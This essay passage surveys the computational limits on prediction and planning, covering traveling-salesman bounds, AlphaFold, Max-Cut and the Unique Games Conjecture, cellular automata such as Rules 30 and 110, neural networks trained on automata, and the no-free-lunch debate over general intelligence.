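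Nobody can compare that many tours one by one, so the method finds upper and lower bounds on the length of the best tour. A heuristic starts with some tour and keeps replacing a few of its links with shorter ones. The length of the resulting tour is the upper bound. Another program solves an easier problem in which the salesman may travel "half" of a link, as long as the links at each city add up to two. Every real tour meets this condition, so the shortest solution to the easier problem cannot be longer than the best tour, and its length is a lower bound. The program then adds conditions that all real tours meet but the current fractional solution violates, which raises the lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the tour is optimal. Otherwise, their difference is the most a better tour could save.

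By 2007, the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible tour, according to Gwern. The known tour is about 7.5 million kilometers long, so the shortest could be at most about 3,600 kilometers shorter. Someone planning vaccine deliveries doesn't need an improvement that small, because traffic alone makes estimated driving times wrong by much more.

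Theorists can guarantee far less in advance. In 1976 Nicos Christofides described a fast method whose tour is at most 50 percent longer than the shortest one, provided that a detour through a third city never shortens a trip. The first improvement on this general guarantee came in 2020 and was minuscule. For points on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found methods in the 1990s that guarantee a tour as close to the shortest as desired, but they are too slow to compete in practice. The programs that planners use get within a fraction of a percent of the shortest tour, although this accuracy isn't guaranteed.

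If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, such as air fares, no fast method can guarantee even a loose approximation unless P = NP. Suppose some flights cost one dollar and all others cost a trillion. A method guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest tour would have to find a tour made only of one-dollar flights whenever one exists. Finding out whether such a tour exists is NP-hard, so approximating the cheapest tour is NP-hard too.

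### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a chain's folded shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot reach its folded shape by trying every possible shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible shapes. Trying them all at $10^{13}$ per second would take more than $10^{27}$ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

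Theorists study protein folding with a simple model in which the chain lies on a grid and each unit either repels water or does not. The best fold brings as many water-repelling units as possible next to each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding it on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and another team proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. These proofs do not rule out a computer that predicts protein structures reliably.

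In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted most protein structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

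The theorem still holds, because it covers every possible chain and cells contain only a tiny, unusual selection of them. Most random chains do not settle into a single stable shape. A cell has no way to solve large NP-hard problems. If a chain's best fold were hard to find, the chain would often end up in another shape, and natural selection would tend to remove such an unreliable protein. The proteins in living things, which have to fold quickly, are therefore mostly easy cases.

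AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure without simulating the folding. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. It also compares the protein with related ones from other species. If a change at one position in the chain usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. Evolution and laboratory work had therefore already done much of the search.

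Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, gives a general account of how data can replace search. In complexity theory, "advice" is information prepared once that a program then uses on every input of a given length. Fortnow treats a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as advice. Training can take months and use hundreds of trillions of tokens, but the finished model answers in seconds or minutes.

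He also proves a limit using cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which turn a short secret key into a much longer string that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. A model that learns as well as possible from such strings will assign nearly equal probability to every string, as if they were noise, even though a short calculation with the key produces each one exactly. Data can replace search only if they contain a pattern that a fast program can find. Epidemiologists and seismologists also have far fewer past disasters to learn from than AlphaFold had protein structures.

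AlphaFold's failures fit this explanation. According to the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, the program's accuracy falls substantially when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. Its predictions are confident for only 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches of these proteins have no fixed shape. Some proteins switch between two shapes. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues found that versions of AlphaFold predicted both shapes for only 35 percent of such proteins that were probably in its training data, and for one of seven outside it.

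In a 2025 study, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on altered proteins. They replaced the amino acids that hold a small molecule in place, so the molecule should no longer have bound there. The programs often put it in the same place anyway. Newer models may do better on these tests. But the results show that a method that learned from typical cases, without a guarantee of accuracy, can fail when someone deliberately changes a familiar case, as the designer of a toxin might.

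### Approximation ratios and Max-Cut

Complexity theorists measure such guarantees by the approximation ratio, which compares a method's answer with the best possible one on the input where the method does worst. A ratio of 0.9 means the method always achieves at least 90 percent of the optimum.

Max-Cut is a standard test case. Suppose a rescue service has two radio frequencies for its stations, and some pairs of stations interfere if they share one. The service wants to put as many of these pairs as possible on different frequencies. If it tosses a coin for each station, each pair has a one-half chance of being separated, so on average the service achieves at least half of the optimum. For a long time nobody could guarantee much more.

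In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the ratio to about 0.878. Their method represents each station $i$ by an arrow $v_i$ of length 1, which may point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, and chooses the directions to maximize

$$\sum_{\text{interfering pairs } (i,j)} \frac{1 - v_i \cdot v_j}{2}.$$

If each arrow pointed in one of two opposite directions, each separated pair would add 1 to the sum and every other pair would add 0, so the sum would equal the number of separated pairs. Allowing more directions can't lower the maximum, so the maximum is at least the number of pairs that the best division separates. A computer can find this maximum quickly, to any desired accuracy. The method then divides the arrows with a random plane through their common starting point and assigns one frequency to each side.

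The plane separates two arrows at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, while the pair added $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the sum. The guarantee is the smallest ratio of these two numbers:

$$\min_{0<\theta\le\pi} \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878,$$

which occurs at an angle of about 134 degrees. With three stations that all interfere with each other, the best arrows lie 120 degrees apart and the sum is 2.25. The plane separates two of the three pairs, and no division can do better.

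After the calculation, the service can also use the sum to check how close its division is to the optimum. If the division separates 980 pairs and the sum is 1,000, the service has at least 98 percent of the optimum for its own network, although no method guaranteed this in advance.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 94 percent) of the optimum for Max-Cut is NP-hard. His result left open whether a better algorithm than Goemans and Williamson's could guarantee 90 percent. The answer turned out to depend on a conjecture that Subhash Khot had made in 2002.

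Khot's conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as $x - y = 3$, where each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock. In each equation, the value of one variable determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every equation, an algorithm can find it easily by guessing a value for one variable, working out the others from it, and trying the next value if a contradiction appears. If 1 percent of the equations are wrong, this method fails, because a chain of a few hundred deductions will probably include a wrong one. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which some assignment satisfies at least 99 percent of the equations from lists in which no assignment satisfies more than 1 percent. He conjectured the same for percentages even closer to 100 and 0, if the variables can take enough values.

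Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on September 11 the mathematician Dor Minzer heard rumors of a proof by OpenAI. He and two graduate students had been writing up a related result, the 4-to-1 conjecture, and published it three days later. The result applies to the rescue service's choice of frequencies. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), even if three frequencies would be enough to prevent all interference, finding an assignment without interference remains NP-hard when the service is given any fixed number of extra frequencies, such as a thousand.

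OpenAI released its model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, along with a computer-checked version. Fortnow (2026) lists the general theorem in *OpenAI Math Collection*. For every fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, a fast translation turns any 3-SAT puzzle into a list of constraints of Khot's kind. If the puzzle has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints. Otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a share $\delta$. With both set to 0.01, these shares are 99 percent and 1 percent.

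Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than methods like Goemans and Williamson's provide. He quotes the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. She noted that OpenAI's model had also proved the main consequences without using the conjecture. One of these proofs shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio above Goemans and Williamson's for Max-Cut.

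Another result concerns Vertex Cover. Suppose a health agency wants to watch every road in a quarantined region with cameras at as few junctions as possible. It can pick any unwatched road, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every road is watched. Any valid plan needs a camera on at least one end of each road picked, and no two of these roads share a junction, so the agency uses at most twice the minimum number of cameras. Fortnow lists the new result that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

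If P ≠ NP, no superintelligence has a fast method that guarantees 88 percent of the optimum for Max-Cut on every network, or a meaningfully better ratio for Vertex Cover than the child's method. These theorems are the skeptic's best answer to the claim that a machine can always settle for an approximation.

For some problems, the guarantee has to be much weaker. One is finding the point on a regular grid in many dimensions that is closest to a given target. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi reports an earlier result that this is hard even to approximate. The result holds even if the answer may be farther away than the closest point by a factor that grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

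But the new theorems limit only what programs can guarantee, and the traveling salesman programs already typically do far better than their guarantees. The hard inputs come from translating logic puzzles through elaborate codes, and Moshkovitz called the one in OpenAI's proof "alien craziness". A real network of radio stations is unlikely to resemble these inputs. If its interference links can be drawn on a map without crossing, for example, a computer can quickly find the exact best division.

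The October release also contained better approximation methods. One always finds a text that contains every fragment in a given collection and is at most twice as long as the shortest such text. This task is similar to assembling a genome from pieces. For some problems, then, theorists had not yet reached the limit of what a fast method can guarantee.

### Optiland

Optiland is Fortnow's name for a world in which computers solve the NP problems that arise in practice but secret codes remain safe. In Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024), he contrasts it with a world that Impagliazzo described in 1995, where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average. Cryptography is impossible in Impagliazzo's world because codes need problems that are hard on average. Complexity theorists have no precise account of what distinguishes the practical problems that are easy in Optiland from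 the hard ones that codes rely on. Researchers who build SAT solvers told Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard.

By June 2026 Fortnow thought that AI and other advances had brought most of the good consequences of P = NP. Predictions he made in 2009 allow a rough check. *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* (cplxphil, 2009) quotes him as predicting that P = NP would make vision, language comprehension and translation trivial and would greatly improve predictions of weather and earthquakes. Computers now see, read and translate well without a proof that P = NP. Nobody can yet predict the date of an earthquake, so Optiland includes less foresight than its name might suggest. The main obstacle is that nobody can measure the stresses deep in the rock, rather than a shortage of computing.

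One reader of Fortnow's 2024 post commented that SAT solvers often fail in practice but that researchers seldom publish the failures. Another said that it is easy to write small formulas that no solver can handle, and that people who use solvers learn to avoid such patterns. Both comments suggest that heuristics look better than they are, because people mostly give them problems they handle well. Heuristics may do worse against threats, which nobody selects for being easy to solve. This selection doesn't account for the traveling salesman records, because lower bounds prove how good those tours are.

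The claim about codes may not last either. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on one kind of encryption. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and that kind of encryption is not widely used.

### When a near miss is harmless

An approximation is good enough when the harm grows in proportion to the error. A vaccine route that is 1 percent too long uses about 1 percent more fuel, and the driver can change it tomorrow if a bridge closes. It also helps if the planner can measure the gap between the approximate answer and the best one in the particular case, as with the world tour, and if that gap is smaller than the errors in the data.

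Other tasks have a threshold of accuracy below which an approximate answer helps little. Suppose 1,000 infected travelers arrive in a country and screening catches 99 percent of them. Ten get through, and if each independently has a 30 percent chance of starting an outbreak, the chance of at least one outbreak is 97 percent. Screening that catches all but one traveler reduces the chance to 30 percent, so most of the protection comes from catching the last 1 percent of travelers. Computer security is similar, since an attacker may need only one flaw.

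An approximate answer is less likely to be good enough against an opponent. A defender who watches 99 percent of the roads will catch most drivers who pick a road at random, but a smuggler who knows which roads are watched will take one of the others.

Planners can sometimes choose where to accept the error. The camera method may use twice as many cameras as necessary, but it leaves no road unwatched. An agency with a fixed number of cameras might have to leave some roads unwatched. When a single miss is fatal, it is better to watch every road and accept the expense of extra cameras. But this requires a full list of the roads, and nobody has such a list of the ways a new pathogen could spread or an attacker could get in.

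## Cellular automata: processes that can only be run step by step

A process with exact rules and a known starting state has only one future, so forecasting it doesn't require searching among many possibilities, as choosing a route or a plan does. A computer can apply the rules repeatedly until it reaches the moment in question. But this may take as many steps as the process itself, and for some very simple processes nobody knows a quicker way.

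The standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once at every step, and a cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Wolfram numbered them by listing the outputs for 111, 110, 101 and so on down to 000, and reading the list as a binary number, so the rule with outputs 00011110 is Rule 30.

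Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbor if the cell itself and its right neighbor are both 0. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. Both rules start here from a single 1:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
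| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

In the first step of Rule 30, the middle cell is 1 and has a 0 on its left, so it takes the opposite of 0 and stays 1. The cell to its right is 0, with another 0 on its right, so it copies the 1 on its left. In the second step, the middle cell is 1 and has a 1 on its left, so it becomes 0.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Over two steps, a cell's own starting value counts twice and cancels out, so the cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells two places away was 1. The same cancellation works for four steps, eight steps and every other power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps are enough to find a cell's value after a million steps. That value depends on 128 starting cells, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Going through all the steps could take a trillion cell updates.

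Nobody has found anything similar for Rule 30. Its middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing its $n$th value takes at least about $n$ operations. No accepted solution seems to have appeared by late 2026. The obvious method takes about $n^2$ operations, so a much faster one could exist even if the answer to the last question is yes.

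### Wolfram's claim and its definitions

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) treated physical processes as computations and suggested that many are computationally irreducible, so a physicist can do little better than simulate every step. Unlike chaos, this obstacle would remain even if the forecaster knew the starting state perfectly.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram added a Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. On this view, a human brain or an AI is one more such process, so it can't systematically predict the others' results in fewer steps than they take. He applies this to machine learning in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) and concludes that AI will never be able to answer every scientific question.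 The principle is an unproven hypothesis.

Even defining irreducibility is difficult. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that requiring every forecaster to pass through exactly the same states as the process is too strict. A program could avoid the original states without really skipping any steps, by computing a slightly altered version of each state and converting only the last one into the right answer.

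They therefore call a process irreducible if every program that computes its $n$th state, for any $n$, must produce along the way data from which all the earlier states can be computed with little extra work. They prove that no program can compute the $n$th state of such a process substantially faster than an efficient simulation. But they leave open the problem of proving that any particular process meets the definition, so Rules 30 and 110 are only candidates.

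Two of their other candidates fail. One is the sequence of powers of two in decimal notation. Doubling a million times means writing about 150 billion digits, but a program that uses repeated squaring and fast multiplication reaches $2^{1,000,000}$ after about 20 squarings and a few doublings, skipping nearly all the powers in between. The other is the $n$th prime number, which fails because mathematicians have long known how to count the primes below a number without listing them.

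In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn mentions a finding that irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents a problem. The powers of two also illustrate this, since $2^n$ in binary is a 1 followed by $n$ zeros. Researchers have studied Rule 30 for much longer than most sequences, but the evidence that it has no shortcut is still that nobody has found one. Theorists had the same kind of evidence for their conjecture about 3SUM, which turned out to be false.

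### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 110

The strongest theorems concern a different rule, Rule 110. As Cook describes it in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1. From suitable starting rows, the rule produces small patterns that travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), Cook proved Wolfram's conjecture that these collisions can carry out any computation. The middle of the starting row encodes a program's data, and patterns that repeat forever on either side provide the rest of what the computation needs.

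Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Since Rule 110 can simulate any program, some questions about its future must be undecidable too. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a particular moving pattern, labeled F, will ever appear from a given middle segment.

The same can happen in physics. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitably shaped landscape of forces in three dimensions can imitate any computer. Almost any question about its long-term motion is therefore undecidable, even if the starting position is known exactly. But the digits of the particle's position have to encode the computer's whole memory. In a device one meter wide, every decimal digit after the tenth describes a distance smaller than an atom, so the slightest disturbance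 would erase most of the memory. Moore's theorem is about an idealized particle, and a real one would probably be unpredictable for more ordinary reasons.

As with planning, the undecidability disappears once the horizon is finite, since anyone can run Rule 110 for a thousand steps. Neary and Woods proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) that predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. A computer can therefore do it in polynomial time, and if many processors working in parallel could do it dramatically faster, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most theorists believe that some problems in P can't be sped up this way, but nobody has proved it. David Griffeath and Cristopher Moore proved in *Life Without Death is P-complete* (1996) that prediction is also P-complete for a two-dimensional automaton in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbors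 are on, and then stays on.

These results are weaker than some later papers suggest. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) says Rule 110's universality means that computing a cell's value requires simulating each step in sequence, but the theorems don't show this. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that no single method can speed up a universal computer much on all its programs, because some problems provably need the time. The figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 takes roughly $T^2$ steps to imitate $T$ steps of a simple computer, so only part of this limit carries over. That part rules out a method that predicts $t$ steps in a time proportional to $\log t$ for every starting row with a short description. No known theorem rules out a method that takes about $\sqrt{t}$ steps, which would be a thousand times faster than the automaton at predicting a million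 steps.

Even less is certain about Rule 30. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (October 2026) conjectures that Rule 30 can compute every yes-or-no function of any number of inputs, given suitable starting patterns.

### Ignoring the details

Forecasters rarely need the value of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested whether a simpler automaton could predict the large-scale behavior of a complicated one. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, using the same symbol for many different blocks. Then they checked whether the symbols alone determined what the symbols would be $N$ steps later. The simplified automaton had to be exactly right for every possible starting row. If one way of assigning symbols failed, they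 tried another.

Rule 146, for example, produces a 1 only from 001, 100 and 111, and its patterns look random. But three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbors are 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends.

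The forecast is exact, but it covers only solid blocks, which soon disappear when the starting row is random. For a given block to be solid after nine steps, 21 particular starting cells must all be 1, and the chance of that is about one in two million. From then on the simplified automaton predicts almost all 0s, while the original automaton continues to produce seemingly random patterns.

Other simplifications keep more of the information people might want. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld group its cells in pairs and record only whether each pair contains zero, one or two cars. The resulting automaton shows where traffic is jammed and where the road is empty, but not how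 individual cars move.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents, formed by swapping left and right or 0 and 1. They searched only small blocks, and they suspect that more computing power would have found simplifications for these rules too. Rule 154 behaves quite simply, so the method does not measure complexity very reliably.

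For Rule 110, they found that some differences between blocks have no effect on the long-term behavior. With blocks of 12 cells, a simplified automaton can omit 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block values. This saves some work but leaves a complicated automaton to run. They also simplified Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 immediately, by recording only whether each block reads 01010. Rule 110 can never produce this sequence, so the prediction that it will not appear is always correct after the starting row, but it does not describe the rest of the row.

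Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. Their results partly support this. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules have a simplification, compared with only about one in 16 million randomly chosen automata with four symbols. The large-scale behavior of a local rule is evidently far from random. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a simplification at a large enough scale, but many of these would be as trivial as the one for Rule 110. A forecaster needs a simplification that answers a particular question, and the experiments do not show how often one exists.

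### Neural networks that try to skip steps

Wolfram used a neural network to look for shortcuts. It had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples of one automaton, each 64 cells wide. He gave it the first half of a run and had it predict the rest without running the rule. It usually predicted the regular parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right, and after a small error the rest of the prediction became worse.

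Wolfram takes the result as a sign of irreducibility, but a network can also miss a shortcut that exists. He writes in the Wolfram Institute essay that later innovations could dramatically improve on his experiments and might change his overall conclusions.

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) measured how much computation a network needs for each step. He trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on rows of 20 cells. Each cell depended on five cells in the previous row, which allows about 4.3 billion rules, and he tested the transformers only on rules absent from training. After seeing ten rows, a four-layer transformer correctly predicted 96 percent of the cells in the next row. Its accuracy was 80 percent when it had to skip one row and below 75 percent when it had to skip two or three. Random guessing gives 50 percent.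 A version that received the rule did no better than about 75 percent when it skipped two or three rows.

Burtsev's transformers needed about 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers to predict one, two, three and four steps ahead. This is what one would expect if the layers carried out the steps one after another instead of using a shortcut, which may not exist for randomly chosen rules.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used a stricter measure that counts only completely correct rows. A small transformer got 95 percent of rows right one step ahead, 40 percent two steps ahead and fewer than 25 percent at three or four. When the researchers trained it to write out every intermediate row, it was almost perfect up to four steps ahead.

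They also gave language models the same task in words, as a game in which friends around a table raise their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted about 72 percent of rounds correctly one step ahead and 69 percent four steps ahead. The small difference suggests that most of its errors came from guessing the wrong rule. Newer models may do much better.

Neural networks can learn a rule and apply it reliably. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a network learned Rule 110's single step with 100 percent accuracy on rows of every length tested. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a transformer could fill in a part of a rule that never occurred in its training data, with up to 100 percent accuracy. Neither network skips any steps. But a superintelligence that had worked out the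 rule could write an ordinary program to run it instead of guessing the outcome.

### Running ahead of the process

Two computers can be equally sophisticated in Wolfram's sense, each able to run any program, even if one is a trillion times faster. Zwirn and Delahaye remark that a modern computer will get a program's result sooner than an old one. Anyone who has the rules and starting state of an irreducible process can therefore predict it with a machine that runs through the steps faster than the process does.

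If an automaton with a million cells takes one step per second, a computer that makes a trillion cell updates per second can simulate a year of it in about half a minute. If the automaton follows Rule 110, adding processors lets the forecaster handle a wider row, but it probably can't shorten the chain of steps by much. Extra processors are more useful for planning, because a superintelligence could compare a thousand possible interventions by running a thousand copies of the simulation at the same time.

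This advantage disappears if the process is as fast as the simulator. A gram of water contains about $3 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and each interacts with its neighbors roughly a trillion times per second. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ operations per second, and needed only one for each interaction, would take about a billion years to simulate one second of the water's behavior. An engineer who wants to know whether a pipe will burst needs only the pressure and a few other averages, which physicists can calculate without tracking each molecule. But such averages may not exist for a program running on a rival's computer that is as fast as the forecaster's.

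A fast computer is also of little use if the starting state is unknown. Under Rule 30, changing a cell always changes its right neighbor at the next step if all the cells farther right stay the same. A single misread cell therefore makes the forecast wrong for the cell a thousand places to its right after exactly a thousand steps, however fast the simulation runs.

Wolfram accepts that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that one can predict with limited effort. He thinks science has always worked within such pockets, and that neural networks that predict protein structures have probably found some that people had missed. A superintelligence might find many more, but Wolfram says nobody knows how significant the undiscovered ones are for the things people care about. Knowing that some other feature of a row in Rule 30 is predictable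 doesn't help a forecaster who needs the exact value of one cell.

A pocket can be more useful for ruling out threats than any number of simulations. A row of 100 cells has about $10^{30}$ possible starting states, far too many to run one by one. But checking the 128 combinations of seven cells that could come before 01010 shows that Rule 110 never produces that pattern, in a row of any length, at any step. No general method of this kind can exist for the moving pattern F, because whether F will ever appear is undecidable.

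## Search without assumptions: the no-free-lunch theorems

Anyone who knows the rule of a cellular automaton can at least run it, but someone who forecasts floods or epidemics usually has to infer the rule from a limited number of observations. The no-free-lunch theorems concern this inference. They apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power, because the machine still lacks information. Skeptics have used them to argue that no intelligence can be general.

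In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved a theorem about learning from examples. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved one about search.

### The theorems and a village with three wells

In the search version, $X$ is a finite set of points that one could examine, $Y$ is a finite set of possible values, and an unknown function $f$ gives each point in $X$ a value from $Y$. A search algorithm takes the points examined so far, with their values, and picks a new point. After $m$ different points, the search gets a score $\Phi$ that depends only on the values it found, in order. For any two algorithms $a$ and $b$,

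$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, b).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, a)$ is the expected score of algorithm $a$ on the function $f$ after it has evaluated $m$ points. The sum runs over all $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible functions, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the sizes of the two sets. Both algorithms therefore have the same average score.

Suppose a village has three wells, and an inspector wants to find a polluted one with as few tests as possible. If 1 means polluted and 0 means clean, there are eight possible functions. One inspector tests the wells in the order 1, 2, 3 and another in the order 2, 3, 1:

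| Wells 1, 2, 3 | Tests needed in order 1, 2, 3 | Tests needed in order 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 (none polluted) | 3 (none polluted) |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Using earlier results to choose the next well would not help. The first well tested is polluted in four of the eight cases, whichever well it is. The second is polluted in two of the four cases that remain, and the third in one of the last two. Over all eight cases, every method produces each possible list of three results exactly once, so any score that depends only on the list has the same average for every method.

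The learning version concerns predictions about points that the learner has not seen:

$$\mathbb{E}(L \mid d, a) = \mathbb{E}(L \mid d, b).$$

Here $d$ is the set of examples seen so far, $a$ and $b$ are learning algorithms, and $L$ is the share of wrong predictions on all other points. The formula applies when every function is equally likely beforehand. If wells 1 and 2 are both polluted, the last two rows of the table remain possible. The prediction that well 3 is polluted is right in one row and wrong in the other, and so is the prediction that it is not polluted.

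An inspector who knows something about the village can do better. If the only source of pollution is a factory beside well 3, and the pollution spreads toward well 1, then only 000, 001, 011 and 111 can occur. Testing well 3 first finds any pollution in one test, while the order 1, 2, 3 may take three.

### What the theorems leave out

The most important assumption is that every function counts equally. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper result in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms have the same average score exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging a function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. The factory example fails this test because 001 can occur but its rearrangement 100 can't. With ten wells there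 are about $10^{308}$ sets of functions, and only 2,047 nonempty ones are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint report that the sets that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed in this way.

Wolpert and Macready also count only distinct points, so repeated tests of the same well add nothing to an algorithm's total, although a real inspector would have to pay for them. They ignore computing time, so the theorem cannot show that a search takes too long to carry out. The theorem also excludes methods that use information about partial solutions, such as the programs that proved traveling salesman tours optimal, which rule out huge numbers of tours without measuring each one. Finally, the sets $X$ and $Y$ are finite, as they are on any digital computer. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds for functions on the real numbers, apart from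 a few extreme cases.

Equal weighting makes the average depend almost entirely on functions without any pattern. One measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A record of whether a river flooded on each of 1,000 days has a short program if it follows a pattern, such as a flood every 50 days. But there are far fewer short programs than records, so fewer than one in 500,000 possible records has a program even 20 bits shorter than the record itself. The others are practically indistinguishable from coin flips, and nobody could learn anything from them about the next day.

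### The case against general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. In his view, humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. He also argued that an AI could not simply keep becoming more intelligent, because intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems.

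*Intelligence is not Artificial* quotes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who put it more bluntly in the same year: "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches." Hoel reasons from evolution, where a mutation that makes an organism fitter in one environment makes it less fit in others.

The theorem returned to the debate in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called human generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that a brain or a large AI model can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

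LeCun and three colleagues then set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that developers should build specialists. They say a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that only folds proteins. They also argue that a finite supply of energy, divided over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That may be a good reason to specialize, but it is a different argument from the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not take effort into account. Also, most of the problems people can't handle are patternless lists of values that nobody needs to predict.

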